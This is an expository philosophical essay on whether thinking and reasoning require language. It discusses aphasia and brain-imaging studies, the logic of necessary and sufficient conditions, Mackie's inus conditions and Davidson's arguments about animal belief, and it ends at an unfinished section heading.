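# Whether thinking and reasoning require language

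## What the question asks: thinking, reasoning and language

Philosophers have long asked whether thinking and reasoning require language, and in recent decades psychologists and neuroscientists have run experiments on the question. It concerns animals and infants, who have no language, people who have lost theirs, and ordinary adults, many of whom have the impression that they think in words.

G.S., a fifty-year-old man with extensive damage to the left side of his brain, has severe aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Given the sentence "The diver splashed the dolphin", he has trouble telling who splashed whom. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave him puzzles in digits. In a typical one, the list 5, 7 turns into 7, 5, 7, and the task is to guess the rule, test the guess on another list, and repeat until it is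 right. The rule in this example could be that the last number is copied to the front, or that the largest number is. A list such as 8, 4, 2 distinguishes the two, because it becomes 2, 8, 4, 2 under the first rule and 8, 8, 4, 2 under the second. G.S. found nearly all the rules and could illustrate some of them himself, such as "reverse the numbers".

If thinking is a kind of silent talking, as many philosophers have held, then a man who has lost most of his grammar should have lost the means to frame a rule like "copy the last number to the front", and G.S.'s success is a puzzle. His success is less surprising if words are labels for thoughts that exist without them. But the case does not refute the silent-talking view, because G.S. had language before his injury and may have used it to learn to reason, a possibility that Kean and colleagues leave open. The task also uses digits, which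 are symbols that stand for numbers by convention, much as words do for what they mean. How much the case proves therefore depends on what one means by thinking, reasoning and language.

### Grades of thinking

The simplest thinking may be no more than perceiving a thing and sorting it, as when a dog sees a cat and treats it as something to chase. Having a belief is more demanding, because a belief can be true or false. A dog that keeps barking up a tree after the cat is out of sight seems to believe that the cat is up there. Philosophers call such a state a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else might doubt or fear the same thing.

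Even "having a thought" is ambiguous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought occur to one. A person knows her address all day but may bring it to mind only once. Malcolm held that a dog can think that the cat is in the tree without the sentence-like thought "the cat is in the tree" ever occurring to it.

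Reasoning is the further step of moving from some information to a conclusion because the information supports it. One can hold two related beliefs without inferring either from the other. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that a dog might believe both that the cat is in the tree and that an animal is in the tree, yet be unable to infer the second from the first. Logicians distinguish two main forms of reasoning. In inductive reasoning, one goes from instances to a general rule, as G.S. did with his lists. In deductive reasoning, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. For example, from "if the block is large, then it is not yellow" and "the block is yellow", it follows that the block is not large.

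Reasoning contrasts with habit or association, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) repeats the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's story of a fox terrier named Tony, who lifted the latch of a garden gate with his head and got out. Tony may have understood that the latch held the gate shut. He may equally have come to associate the latch with the street, and pushed at it without knowing how it worked. Experimenters therefore change the situation and see whether the behaviour carries over. Honeybees, for example, learned to pick the corridor that was the same colour as the room they had just left. When the cues were smells instead, they picked the corridor with the same smell. A habit tied to one colour cannot explain that. It is less clear whether this amounts to reasoning, since applying a general rule is different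 from drawing a conclusion from premises.

Finally, people think about their own thoughts, as when someone wonders whether she really saw a cat or only a shadow. This counts as reasoning when she draws a conclusion from it, such as that she should look again. The philosopher José Bermúdez argues that this kind of thinking requires language, because we can examine a thought only by means of a sentence that expresses it. His argument is compatible with the view that a dog can recognise a cat, or believe that it is in the tree, without words.

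Some famous disagreements are partly about which grade is meant. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought it as evident as any truth that animals reason, but by "reason" he meant only a disposition to associate ideas on the basis of past experience. By that definition, Tony reasons whichever story about the latch is right. The usual objection is that the definition is too broad, because one belief can be a good or bad ground for another and a mere association can't be. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, define thought almost as broadly as Hume defined reason, though for a different purpose. They include all of our knowledge of the world and the inferences and predictions we draw from it.

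### Four things called language

A public language, such as English or Nicaraguan Sign Language, is shared by a community whose members speak, write or sign it to one another. In most of the old debate, "language" means a public language, and it means the same below when it stands alone.

Neuroscientists often use "language" to mean a capacity of the individual brain. Its physical basis is the language network, a set of connected areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to words and sentence structure. Researchers find the network by comparing the brain's responses to different kinds of material. Fedorenko's team report that it responds most to a sentence such as "A girl is playing in the sand", less to a list of unconnected words, and least to made-up strings like "u blunker". The drop from sentences to word lists suggests that the network processes how words combine,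 and the further drop to nonwords suggests that it also processes what words mean. The same areas respond whether words are heard, read or signed. They are also active when a person speaks or writes, so they cannot be merely part of hearing or of moving the mouth. When a brain-imaging study reports that a task does not involve language, it usually means that this network showed little response.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the hypothesis of a mental language its standard defence in 1975. He proposed that we think in an inner system of symbols with its own grammar, which nobody learns or speaks. Preston, in his *Introduction* to the philosophical tradition he calls lingualism, uses Stephen Schiffer's phrase to explain that believing it is raining means having a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". Lingualists can then explain why a word is sometimes on the tip of one's tongue.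 The thinker already has the thought in the mental language but momentarily fails to translate it into English.

The widest sense of "language" covers any symbol system, that is, any set of physical tokens that stand for things and that people or machines combine and transform by rules. The numeral "9" stands for the same number as the word "nine" but belongs to no particular public language, so a German and a Korean can do the same sum with it. On a map, a dot stands for a town and the distance between two dots stands for the distance between two towns, so a traveller can work out which of two roads is shorter even though no sentence on the map gives the answer. If Fodor is right, there are also mental sentences, which contain no words of any public language. An English speaker and a Korean speaker who both believe that it is raining could have the same mental sentence, even though they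 would use different words if they muttered it under their breath.

Given these different senses, "thinking requires language" is at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Fodor could say that G.S. reasons in a mental language that his injury spared. A philosopher who thinks that reasoning needs symbols of some kind can point to the digits. Neither has to say that G.S. needs English to reason.

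### From Plato to brain imaging

People have identified thought with speech since at least Plato's time. In his dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a talk that the soul has with itself, asking and answering questions, and says that an opinion is the statement it finally settles on. Plato clearly used conversation as the model for thought, but *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* warns against reading Fodor's mental language into this description, or assuming that Plato had in mind a private inner space of the modern sort.

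In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle distinguished thought from language. He wrote that spoken words are symbols of mental experience and written words are symbols of spoken ones. He added that speech and writing differ between peoples, but the mental experiences are the same for all. On this view, thought comes first, and words are a local convention for communicating it. Aristotle still did not credit other animals with reason, and he defined the human being as the rational animal.

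In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes used speech to test whether animals reason. He observed that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never use them to show that they understand what they are saying. He argued that their vocal organs cannot explain this, because people who are born deaf and lack speech still invent signs to make their thoughts known. Low intelligence cannot explain it either, he argued, because even the dullest people manage to talk. He concluded that animals do not merely have less reason than people but "have none at all". In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which *Descartes on the significance of language* reproduces in translation, he specified that words or signs count as speech only if they bear on some topic and do not simply express a passion. A magpie that says good-day to its mistress because she has always given it a titbit, for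 example, is expressing its hope of eating.

Descartes treated speech as evidence of thought, although people often cite him as holding that thought depends on language. He called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body" and accepted that human infants think before they can talk. The deaf people in his example invent signs to express their thoughts, so presumably they have the thoughts already. His argument is weakest where he infers from animals' silence that they have no thoughts to express. In the Newcastle letter he defended this inference by saying that dogs show us their passions and would show us their thoughts too if they had any. But a dog might have thoughts and be unable to build sentences out of them. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a similar explanation in 2002, suggesting that animals lack the ability to make endlessly many expressions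 from a limited stock of elements.

Descartes thought the answer mattered greatly because, if the souls of animals were like ours, we would have no more to hope or fear after this life than flies and ants have. Later readers accused him of holding that animals feel nothing. In *Brute to the Brutes* (1978), Cottingham calls this view a "monstrous thesis" and finds no evidence that Descartes held it. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree. People still appeal to the distinction between human and animal minds when they justify or attack the use of animals for food, medical research and entertainment.

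In the twentieth century philosophers turned to language to study thought. The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1918 that a thought, itself immaterial, is clothed in a sentence and so becomes something we can grasp. Bertrand Russell analysed believing, hoping and fearing as relations between a person and a proposition, which is where the term "propositional attitude" comes from. Preston notes that Russell kept changing his mind about whether propositions are made of language. The young Ludwig Wittgenstein went furthest, writing in his notebook in 1916 that "Thinking is a kind of language." But when Russell asked him what a thought is made of, he replied that he did not know and that psychology would have to find out. Russell's analysis does not imply that only users of sentences have beliefs, but the idea comes easily because we use sentences to identify beliefs, and Donald Davidson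 later argued for it outright. Fodor placed the sentences inside the head, where animals might have them too.

Experiments have changed the debate since about 2000. Some early brain scans seemed to favour the view that we think in language. The New York Times (2024) reports that when Evelina Fedorenko began her work in 2009, studies had found the same regions active in language and in reasoning or arithmetic. Those studies averaged the scans of all their volunteers. Language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and their exact position varies from person to person, so an average can show an overlap that no single brain contains. Fedorenko collected enough data from each volunteer to map that person's own language network, and found that the network stayed quiet while the volunteer solved puzzles. Meanwhile, other researchers were testing people with aphasia and devising tasks for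 animals and for infants too young to talk.

Language models, neural networks that first learn to predict text, raise the converse question of whether skill with language also produces the ability to reason. Descartes was sure that no machine could arrange words to reply to whatever was said in its presence. Language models can do this, so apt conversation is no longer unique to humans. They also solve many reasoning problems.

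Fedorenko concludes that we do not need language to think, but the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times that she and her colleagues go too far in banishing language from thought. He said that people can have thoughts without language but that language can enhance them, and that someone thinking about democracy may well rehearse conversations about it. Kean and colleagues, including Fedorenko, accept that words can help with some tasks by letting a person offload the intermediate steps of a problem. They add that digits and diagrams can do the same, and that nobody yet knows whether words are special in this respect.

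## Necessary and sufficient: the different claims and what would refute each

Fedorenko may be right that people do not need language to think, and Dove may also be right that language enhances thought, because something can help without being necessary. Writing the claims as conditionals makes it easier to see which ones conflict. If language is necessary for reasoning, then any creature that reasons has language, and if it is sufficient, then any creature that has language reasons.

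If language is necessary for reasoning, then a creature without language does not reason. Philosophers usually apply the claim in this form to animals. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* sets out Donald Davidson's argument that animals have no propositional attitudes, because anything with propositional attitudes has language and animals do not have language. The argument is valid, and few people dispute that animals lack language in Davidson's sense, so whether it succeeds depends on the premise that propositional attitudes require language.

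Neither claim entails the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of Nellie, who has a trunk if she is an elephant, but who might have a trunk and be a tapir. In the same way, reasoning might require language even if some fluent speakers cannot reason, or language might guarantee reasoning even if crows reason without it. One can also accept both. According to Roskies, Davidson thought "having the gift of tongues" was both necessary and sufficient for propositional attitudes.

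In textbook logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so each claim has exactly one kind of counterexample.

| | Reasons | Does not reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has language | Fits both claims | Refutes "if it has language, it reasons" |
| Has no language | Refutes "if it reasons, it has language" | Fits both claims |

An adult who speaks and reasons well fits both claims, and so does an animal that can do neither. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, cites studies in which children with better language were also better at working out what someone with a false belief will do. That correlation would be expected if language were necessary for such reasoning, but also if the two simply developed at the same time. Reasoning without language would refute the necessity claim, and language without reasoning would refute the sufficiency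 claim, so researchers look for people with severe aphasia who can still solve puzzles and for fluent speakers who cannot. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that both exist. Much of the dispute is about how to classify particular cases, since a defender of the necessity claim can reply that the patient has some language left, or that a crow that seems to reason is acting from habit.

A conditional also leaves open which of the two things depends on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Perhaps Lambert's contributions make seminars good, or perhaps he is just good at choosing which ones to attend. Similarly, if every creature with language reasons, language may have given them that ability, or it may be that only creatures that already reason can learn a language. In the second case, having language would guarantee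 the ability to reason without producing it. Descartes held a view close to this, since he thought that people can speak relevantly because they have reason.

Some philosophers conclude from such examples that "necessary" and "sufficient" are not simply converses. Gomes (2009), in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, replies that they always are when properly interpreted, but that one must distinguish conditionals that give a sufficient cause from those that give a necessary one. The table holds on either view, but it does not show what causes what.

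### Scope, strength and timing

A crow that reasons without language refutes the claim that all reasoning needs language, but refuting the claim that algebra needs language would take a creature that does algebra without it. Defenders of the view that thought needs language can therefore reasonably respond to each counterexample by limiting their claim to a narrower kind of thought. Some narrow version is almost certainly true. Carruthers points out that scientists developed concepts such as electron and DNA over many years of joint work, and that a person without language could hardly acquire them.

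Anyone who retreats to the narrower claim has to make it definite enough to test. Fedorenko and colleagues ask its defenders to define the kind of thought they mean and, ideally, to name a task that engages it. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves conclude only that language is not necessary for any form of thought tested so far, and they allow that someone may yet find a task that people with aphasia fail for lack of language.

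In their review, claims about language and thought differ along four dimensions, including scope and strength. A strong claim is that language is indispensable for a task, and a weaker one is that it only makes people faster or more accurate. A patient who solves a puzzle without language refutes the strong claim, but to refute the weaker one she would have to solve it as quickly and accurately as she would have with language. Some deaf children who grow up without a language learn to reason about relations, but later than other children. That they learn at all counts against strict necessity, while the delay is what one would expect if language helps.

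The proposals also differ over which features of language matter. Some concern words and sentence structure, which all languages have, and others concern a peculiarity of one language. In Yucatec Maya, for instance, speakers rarely mark plurals, and many nouns work grammatically like "mud" in English. Carruthers reports studies in which Yucatec speakers judged objects to be alike by their material, while English speakers went by shape. Such a comparison can show that the language people speak affects what they notice, but not whether they need a language to sort objects, because both groups have one.

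The remaining dimension is timing. Language might be necessary for acquiring a kind of reasoning (developmental necessity), as someone may need a recipe book to learn to bake a cake but not to bake one afterwards. It might be necessary on each occasion (online necessity), as an oven is needed for every cake but is not part of it. Or a sentence might be part of the thought itself (constitutive necessity), as flour is part of the cake. Constitutive necessity implies online necessity, because nobody can have a thought that is partly made of language without using language at the time. The converse does not hold, because language could be needed every time without being part of the thought.

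Constitutive claims come in two strengths. The stronger is that thought without language is impossible because of what "thought" means. Carruthers attributes this view to Davidson, Michael Dummett and others, but rejects it. He holds the weaker view that human minds happen to work in such a way that sentences carry some thoughts, namely those that combine information from different domains, such as geometry and colour. An animal that combined such information without language would refute the stronger claim but not Carruthers's, which is only about humans.

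Studying adults who have lost language can show whether people need it while they reason. Patients such as G.S., who solved the puzzles as well as a control group according to the McGovern Institute, are evidence against online necessity for that kind of reasoning, and against constitutive necessity too. Neither these patients nor scans of healthy adults whose language network stays quiet while they reason are evidence against developmental necessity, because the people studied grew up with language.

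Testing developmental necessity requires creatures that never had a language. If they can do a given kind of reasoning, the claim is false for that kind. Failure is harder to interpret. Carruthers notes that children learn much of what they know by being told, so a child without language also misses a great deal of information and teaching. That loss may explain her difficulties even if language plays no part in the reasoning itself.

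Fedorenko and colleagues also cite scans of young children, in whom language and reasoning already occupy separate brain systems. They take this to contradict the idea that early thinking relies on language. The inference seems too quick, because a child might use words at two to learn a way of reasoning that no longer involves them at four. The language areas are selective for language by the age of four, but Fedorenko and colleagues say it is unknown how those areas change between six months and three years, when children begin to link words to meanings.

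### A guarantee or a means

"Language is sufficient for reasoning" can mean that anyone who has language can reason. A single fluent speaker who cannot reason would refute this claim. Fedorenko and colleagues reject it when they write that intact language does not bring an ability to think "for free", and they cite people with brain damage who keep their command of language but have trouble solving problems.

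Calling language sufficient for reasoning can also mean that the right kind of learner can acquire reasoning through language. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used "sufficient" in this looser way in 1976, when they proposed that any large enough symbol system can be organised to act intelligently. One learner who acquires reasoning through language is enough to establish the claim, and one who fails to do so does not refute it. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, therefore treats language models as a "possibility proof" that learning a language from large amounts of text can by itself produce significant cognitive abilities.

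A critic can still deny that the models' success shows reasoning, or accept that it does but credit something other than language. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) say that the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material, on wordless versions of the tasks. They predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds, among other things.

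Even a clear result would leave the word "language" ambiguous. A student who knows Esperanto grammar and thirty words has learned some language, while one who has read an Esperanto encyclopaedia has also learned a great many facts. Language models are like the second student. Rothschild accepts that we can't separate their learning a language from their learning what people have said in it, and he adds that the same is true of children. The models' success is therefore evidence that a language together with a vast amount of information expressed in it can be a means to reasoning, but much weaker evidence that words and grammar alone would be enough.

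### Contributing without being necessary or sufficient

The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what experts mean when they say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. According to Mackie, they mean that the short-circuit, the flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions would not have started it without the short-circuit. They do not mean that the short-circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too, or that it was sufficient by itself, since nothing would have burned without the flammable material, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

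Mackie called such a factor an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". A is an inus condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. In the fire example, A is the short-circuit, X is everything else the short-circuit needed to start the fire, and Y covers all the other ways the house could have caught fire.

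To see one way language could contribute to reasoning, suppose a shepherd wants to know each evening whether any of her sheep are missing, and there are only two ways to find out. She can count them out in the morning, remember the total and count them back in. Or she can put a pebble in a bag for each sheep that leaves and take one out for each that returns, so that a leftover pebble means a missing sheep.

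A shepherd can check whether any sheep are missing by counting them or by matching them to pebbles. Knowing the number words is not sufficient for this, because a child who can only recite them like a rhyme lacks the rest of the counting method. It is not necessary either, because the pebbles work without number words. But when the shepherd counts, she needs the words, because if she only pointed at each sheep in turn, she would have no total to compare with the morning's.

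Mackie adds that the "necessary part" can be replaceable, as long as the other parts would fail without it or a substitute. The shepherd could make written marks instead of saying number words and otherwise count in the same way. Words can matter to a piece of reasoning even if another symbol could have replaced them.

Suppose the shepherd has a stroke, loses her number words, and still finds out each evening whether a sheep is missing. This proves that the words are unnecessary for the task, but does not show how she did it before. She may have used pebbles all along, or she may have counted until the stroke and then switched. To find out, we would have to have observed her before the stroke. For the same reason, researchers who want to know how most people reason cannot rely on patients alone, so they also scan healthy volunteers.

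Mackie's analysis has a well-known flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains with an example adapted from Bertrand Russell. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. Given suitable background conditions, the Manchester hooters satisfy the definition of an inus condition for the Londoners' leaving, although they don't cause it; both events happen because it is five o'clock. Mackie saw this problem and suggested, as a first approximation, asking whether someone could have prevented the effect by preventing the supposed cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not have kept the Londoners at work.

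Language and reasoning could be correlated only because both improve as a child's brain matures. To test whether language contributes to reasoning, researchers have to change the language and keep everything else the same. Lupyan and colleagues cite experiments in which people with otherwise identical experience learned categories more easily when the categories had names. They also report that interfering with people's use of language made it harder for them to learn rules. These results are better evidence of a contribution than any correlation. However, Fedorenko and colleagues caution that some behavioural effects of this sort may not come from the language network.

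### Inferences that do not follow

The aphasia study shows that people can reason without language, but nothing follows from this about what a machine can learn from text. Language could be sufficient for reasoning without being necessary. A Chinese news article about the study, 虎嗅网's *MIT脑科学研究证实逻辑推理不依赖语言，思维与语言可分离* (2026), comes close to arguing that because reasoning does not need language, a system trained on language cannot learn to reason. It concludes that models trained on language alone cannot reach true general intelligence. Its other arguments, for example that models lack bodily experience and cannot check what they say against the world, may be sound, but the study does not support them. In the summary of a talk on language models, Fedorenko says that the evidence shows language is not necessary for thinking, and then asks separately whether it could be sufficient.

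A second mistake is to infer from "not necessary" that language contributes nothing. Lupyan and colleagues accuse Fedorenko's team of something like this, under the heading "Neural dissociations do not imply lack of causality". They suggest that the processing of sounds and grammar becomes specialised with practice and so comes to occupy its own brain areas, while what people have learned through language still shapes the rest of their thinking. They compare this with language models, which appear to use different circuits to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient. They say it would be wrong to conclude that a model's skill at diagnosis is independent of language.

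This is logically right, but it defends some claims about language's contribution better than others. If people used the language network as a tool while reasoning, one would expect it to be active. Carruthers draws a comparison with vision. When asked aloud what shape the capital letter A encloses, people seem to answer by picturing the letter, and many of the brain areas active in seeing are also active in imagining. Scans of people solving logic problems do not show similar activity in the language areas, which is evidence against language contributing while they solve those problems. The scans are hardly evidence against language having helped the ability to develop. Fedorenko and colleagues call the evidence on whether language helps thinking, or helps it develop, "complex and controversial", which is more cautious than the title of their review.

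Even if language is enough to make one system reason, it does not follow that every reasoner needs it, just as birds fly without the jet engines that get aeroplanes into the air. Rothschild thinks that language models make it more plausible that language transformed human thought, but he notes that they start with far less built-in structure than people do, learn from vastly more text, and lack people's non-linguistic abilities. He proposes that language makes some inferences much easier by leaving out irrelevant detail, and says this could be true even if language is not necessary.

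Finally, people move from the claim that language is the best evidence of thought to the claim that it is a condition of thought. Roskies compares language with the rash that can accompany Lyme disease. A doctor rightly takes the rash as evidence of the disease, although some people have one without the other. Similarly, conversation may be our best evidence of what someone believes, but an animal that cannot talk may still have beliefs. Its behaviour can also be evidence of them, though fallible, if we can predict what it does by assuming that it wants food and believes the food is behind a door.

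Davidson had a reason to resist the comparison with Lyme disease, which a person has or does not have, whatever the doctor can find out. He held that a creature has beliefs by virtue of being interpretable, so there is no further fact about its beliefs for the best interpretation to miss. If he is right, it is hard to separate what counts as evidence for a belief from what it takes to have one. But Roskies points out that this does not yet show that belief requires language, because we interpret what people do as well as what they say, and we can interpret much of what animals do. To exclude animals, Davidson needed a further argument that only a creature with language can have beliefs to interpret.

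## Philosophical arguments that thought depends on public language

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that language is constitutively necessary for thought, meaning that nothing could count as a belief unless the believer had a language. By "thought" he meant only propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He did not deny that dogs see, learn and feel.

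Davidson took his test case from Malcolm. In his retelling, a dog is chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak when the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs on to the oak, stands on its hind legs and paws at the trunk. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, since a false belief seems the best explanation of why it is at the wrong tree. Davidson (1975), discussing a version with a squirrel, admitted that it is not hard to credit the dog with such a belief, but he gave several reasons for doubting that the dog has one.

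### Which belief does the dog have?

When we report a belief, our choice of words matters. In an example that Roskies gives, Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but not that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Davidson asked how this could work for a dog. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Or suppose a dog wags its tail because its owner is home, and the owner is the president of the United States. Does the dog believe that the president is home? We could ask a person, but we can't ask the dog. The argument runs as follows:

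1. Beliefs have definite contents, so believing that the cat is in the oak is different from believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight.
2. Only a creature with language has states with such definite contents.
3. Therefore only a creature with language has beliefs.

Roskies objects that Davidson shows at most that beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, not that nothing else has them. Sentences in Fodor's mental language could be just as definite, and a dog might have such sentences. She also asks whether all our beliefs are definite. For example, a woman who believes that her keys are "somewhere by the door" may have no view on whether the hall shelf counts.

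Behaviour can also settle some of these questions. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the same tree as last time. If the dog loses sight of the cat in a later chase and heads straight for the oak, that is some evidence that it remembers the tree. If the president loses an election and the dog greets him just as before, the dog's beliefs about him presumably don't involve his office. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argued in "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000) that animals can have simple thoughts, those their behaviour can express. When we say the dog believes its owner is home, our words may be more detailed than its belief, but the dog may still have a belief.

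Glock's view also explains why some thoughts seem out of a dog's reach. According to the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. Cowering can express the expectation of a beating, but it is hard to think of anything a dog could do to express "tomorrow".

Davidson also argued that beliefs come only in networks:

1. To believe anything about trees, a creature must have many other beliefs about trees, for example that they have leaves and roots and do not fly.
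2. A creature without language does not have enough of these other beliefs.
3. Therefore a creature without language believes nothing about trees.

Stephen Stich found this argument attractive but did not fully accept it. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* describes beliefs and desires as states that together produce action, so a hungry dog that believes there is a meaty bone somewhere will go and get it. By this standard, dogs have beliefs. But a dog does not know what bones do in a body, so it is doubtful that its belief is about bones in our sense. Stich ends by paraphrasing his young son on whether animals have beliefs: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

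Davidson gave no list of the beliefs a creature needs, and without one, it is hard to exclude the dog. It may well believe that cats climb trees, that trees stay where they are, and that a cat in a tree is out of reach. A three-year-old who says "The cat is in the tree" may not know much more. If her network of beliefs is large enough, the dog's might be too. The network may also be patchy. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can have reasons for acting that are tied to one context. For example, a monkey might work out which of two rivals ranks higher but be unable to make a similar comparison between two foods.

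Davidson conceded that these considerations "do not amount to a demonstration that language is necessary to thought". He took them to suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. He relied on a different argument for the stronger conclusion.

### Does believing require the concept of belief?

Roskies calls this Davidson's "Master Argument" and reconstructs it in four steps:

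1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. Therefore, if it has propositional attitudes, it has language.

The argument is valid, and the first step is plausible, since someone who hopes that her train is late must have some beliefs about trains. The second step is more surprising, because it seems that a child could believe many things before she had any idea what a belief is. Davidson's reason was that nobody could have a belief without understanding that it might be false. His example was a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. The man realises that his belief was wrong, as well as giving it up.

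Davidson did not think that correcting an animal's behaviour gives it this understanding. He compared house-training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. He thought that neither the dog nor the bathtub learns that what it did before was incorrect.

John Searle replied in "Animal Minds" (1994) that animals correct their beliefs all the time by looking. If Malcolm's dog notices the cat in the maple, it will leave the oak and run to the maple. The dog needs to see the cat to do this, but it doesn't need the concept of belief. Ulrike Pompe-Alama, in a commentary on Roskies, similarly suggests that a creature might need the concept to recognise that it has beliefs, but not to have them. Davidson could answer that the dog merely exchanges one disposition for another, but this would assume that a creature can't believe something without knowing that it believes it, which is the point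 in dispute.

Roskies argues that the phrase "concept of belief" could mean three things, and that Davidson does not establish both the second and third steps under any one of these meanings.

| Meaning of "concept of belief" | Does belief require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can have false beliefs | No, because two-year-olds have beliefs but fail tests of this understanding | Perhaps, unless infants have it too |
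| Being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others | Davidson does not show that it does | Not for simple states such as seeing; less clear for beliefs |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, because infants and monkeys seem to grasp this |

To test whether a child understands false beliefs, psychologists usually tell a story in which someone puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. They then ask the child where the first person will look for it. Most children under four point to where the toy really is. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they have beliefs.

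Some psychologists reply that the test requires too much language. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-olds look longer when someone searches for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believes it to be. If such infants understand false beliefs, the second step may still hold, but the third fails, because they have hardly any language. Roskies allows that the infants may have only a forerunner of the concept, and later attempts to repeat findings of this kind have had mixed results. But the argument still has a problem if infants and toddlers lack the concept, because the second step is then in doubt again.

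Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he meant something less demanding, only the contrast between how things are and how one takes them to be. On this reading, the problem is the third step. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies suggests that an infant need only form an image of what is behind the screen, compare that image with what it sees, and trust its eyes over the image.

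An infant's long look may not show surprise in Davidson's sense, however. The infant could detect a mismatch without realising that it had expected anything, much as a spell-checker detects a misspelling. If Davidson insists that surprise includes this realisation, then it requires thoughts about one's own beliefs, and it is implausible that every believer has those. The argument seems convincing only if "concept of belief" means something less demanding in the second step than in the third, which would make the argument invalid.

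The remaining meaning is the ability to attribute mental states. In a study that Roskies cites, Brian Hare and colleagues found that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival cannot see and hold back when the rival can see it. This suggests that chimpanzees can keep track of what others see. It is less clear that any animal attributes beliefs, and Roskies accepts that attributing them might require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to have them.

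### Two speakers and a shared world

Davidson's main reason for thinking that the concept of belief requires language was an idea he called triangulation. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) explains that the idea began as an analogy with surveying, where a surveyor can calculate the distance to a tower by sighting it from both ends of a line of known length. Davidson thought that it likewise takes two creatures to determine what a thought is about.

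When a child sees a cat and says "cat", her response has many causes, including the cat, the light it reflects and the image on her retina. Davidson asked why her word is about the cat and not the image. His answer was that her father is responding to the cat too, and also to what she says. The cat is the cause they share, whereas each has a separate retinal image. This gives the following argument:

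1. A thought is about a particular thing only if something singles that thing out from the other causes of the thinker's response.
2. Only interaction with another creature that responds to the same thing can single it out.
3. To have a thought about the thing, one must also understand that one could be wrong about it.
4. One can understand this only by interpreting what someone else says and comparing it with one's own view.
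5. Therefore only a creature that interprets speech has thoughts.

The first two steps do not require speech. If two dogs were chasing Malcolm's cat, each could respond to the cat and to the other's barking. Bar-On explains in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (2019) that Davidson called this "pure" triangulation and thought it insufficient, because neither dog treats the other as having a view that may be mistaken. Two people can treat each other this way. If one says the cat is in the oak and the other saw it climb the maple, they can recognise that at least one of them is wrong.

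Even the second step is doubtful. A dog circling a tree keeps tracking the cat even as the cat's image on the dog's retina changes. The dog's perception may therefore be enough to single out the cat from the other causes, without a second creature. Tyler Burge defends a view of this sort and, according to Bar-On, credits even arthropods with perceptual representations of an objective world.

Roskies also sees no reason why comparing views should require speech when joint action might be enough, as when one animal searches where its companion does not. She further argues that triangulation cannot explain how anyone arrives at the idea of an external world, because treating another creature as having its own view already requires seeing it as part of a world outside one's own mind.

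Davidson acknowledged that he had not proved the crucial step in his argument, which is that a person can grasp the difference between belief and truth only by sharing a world with someone else and knowing that they share it. "I confess I do not know how to show this", he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else anyone could come to grasp the difference.

### Could we ever confirm that a dog thinks?

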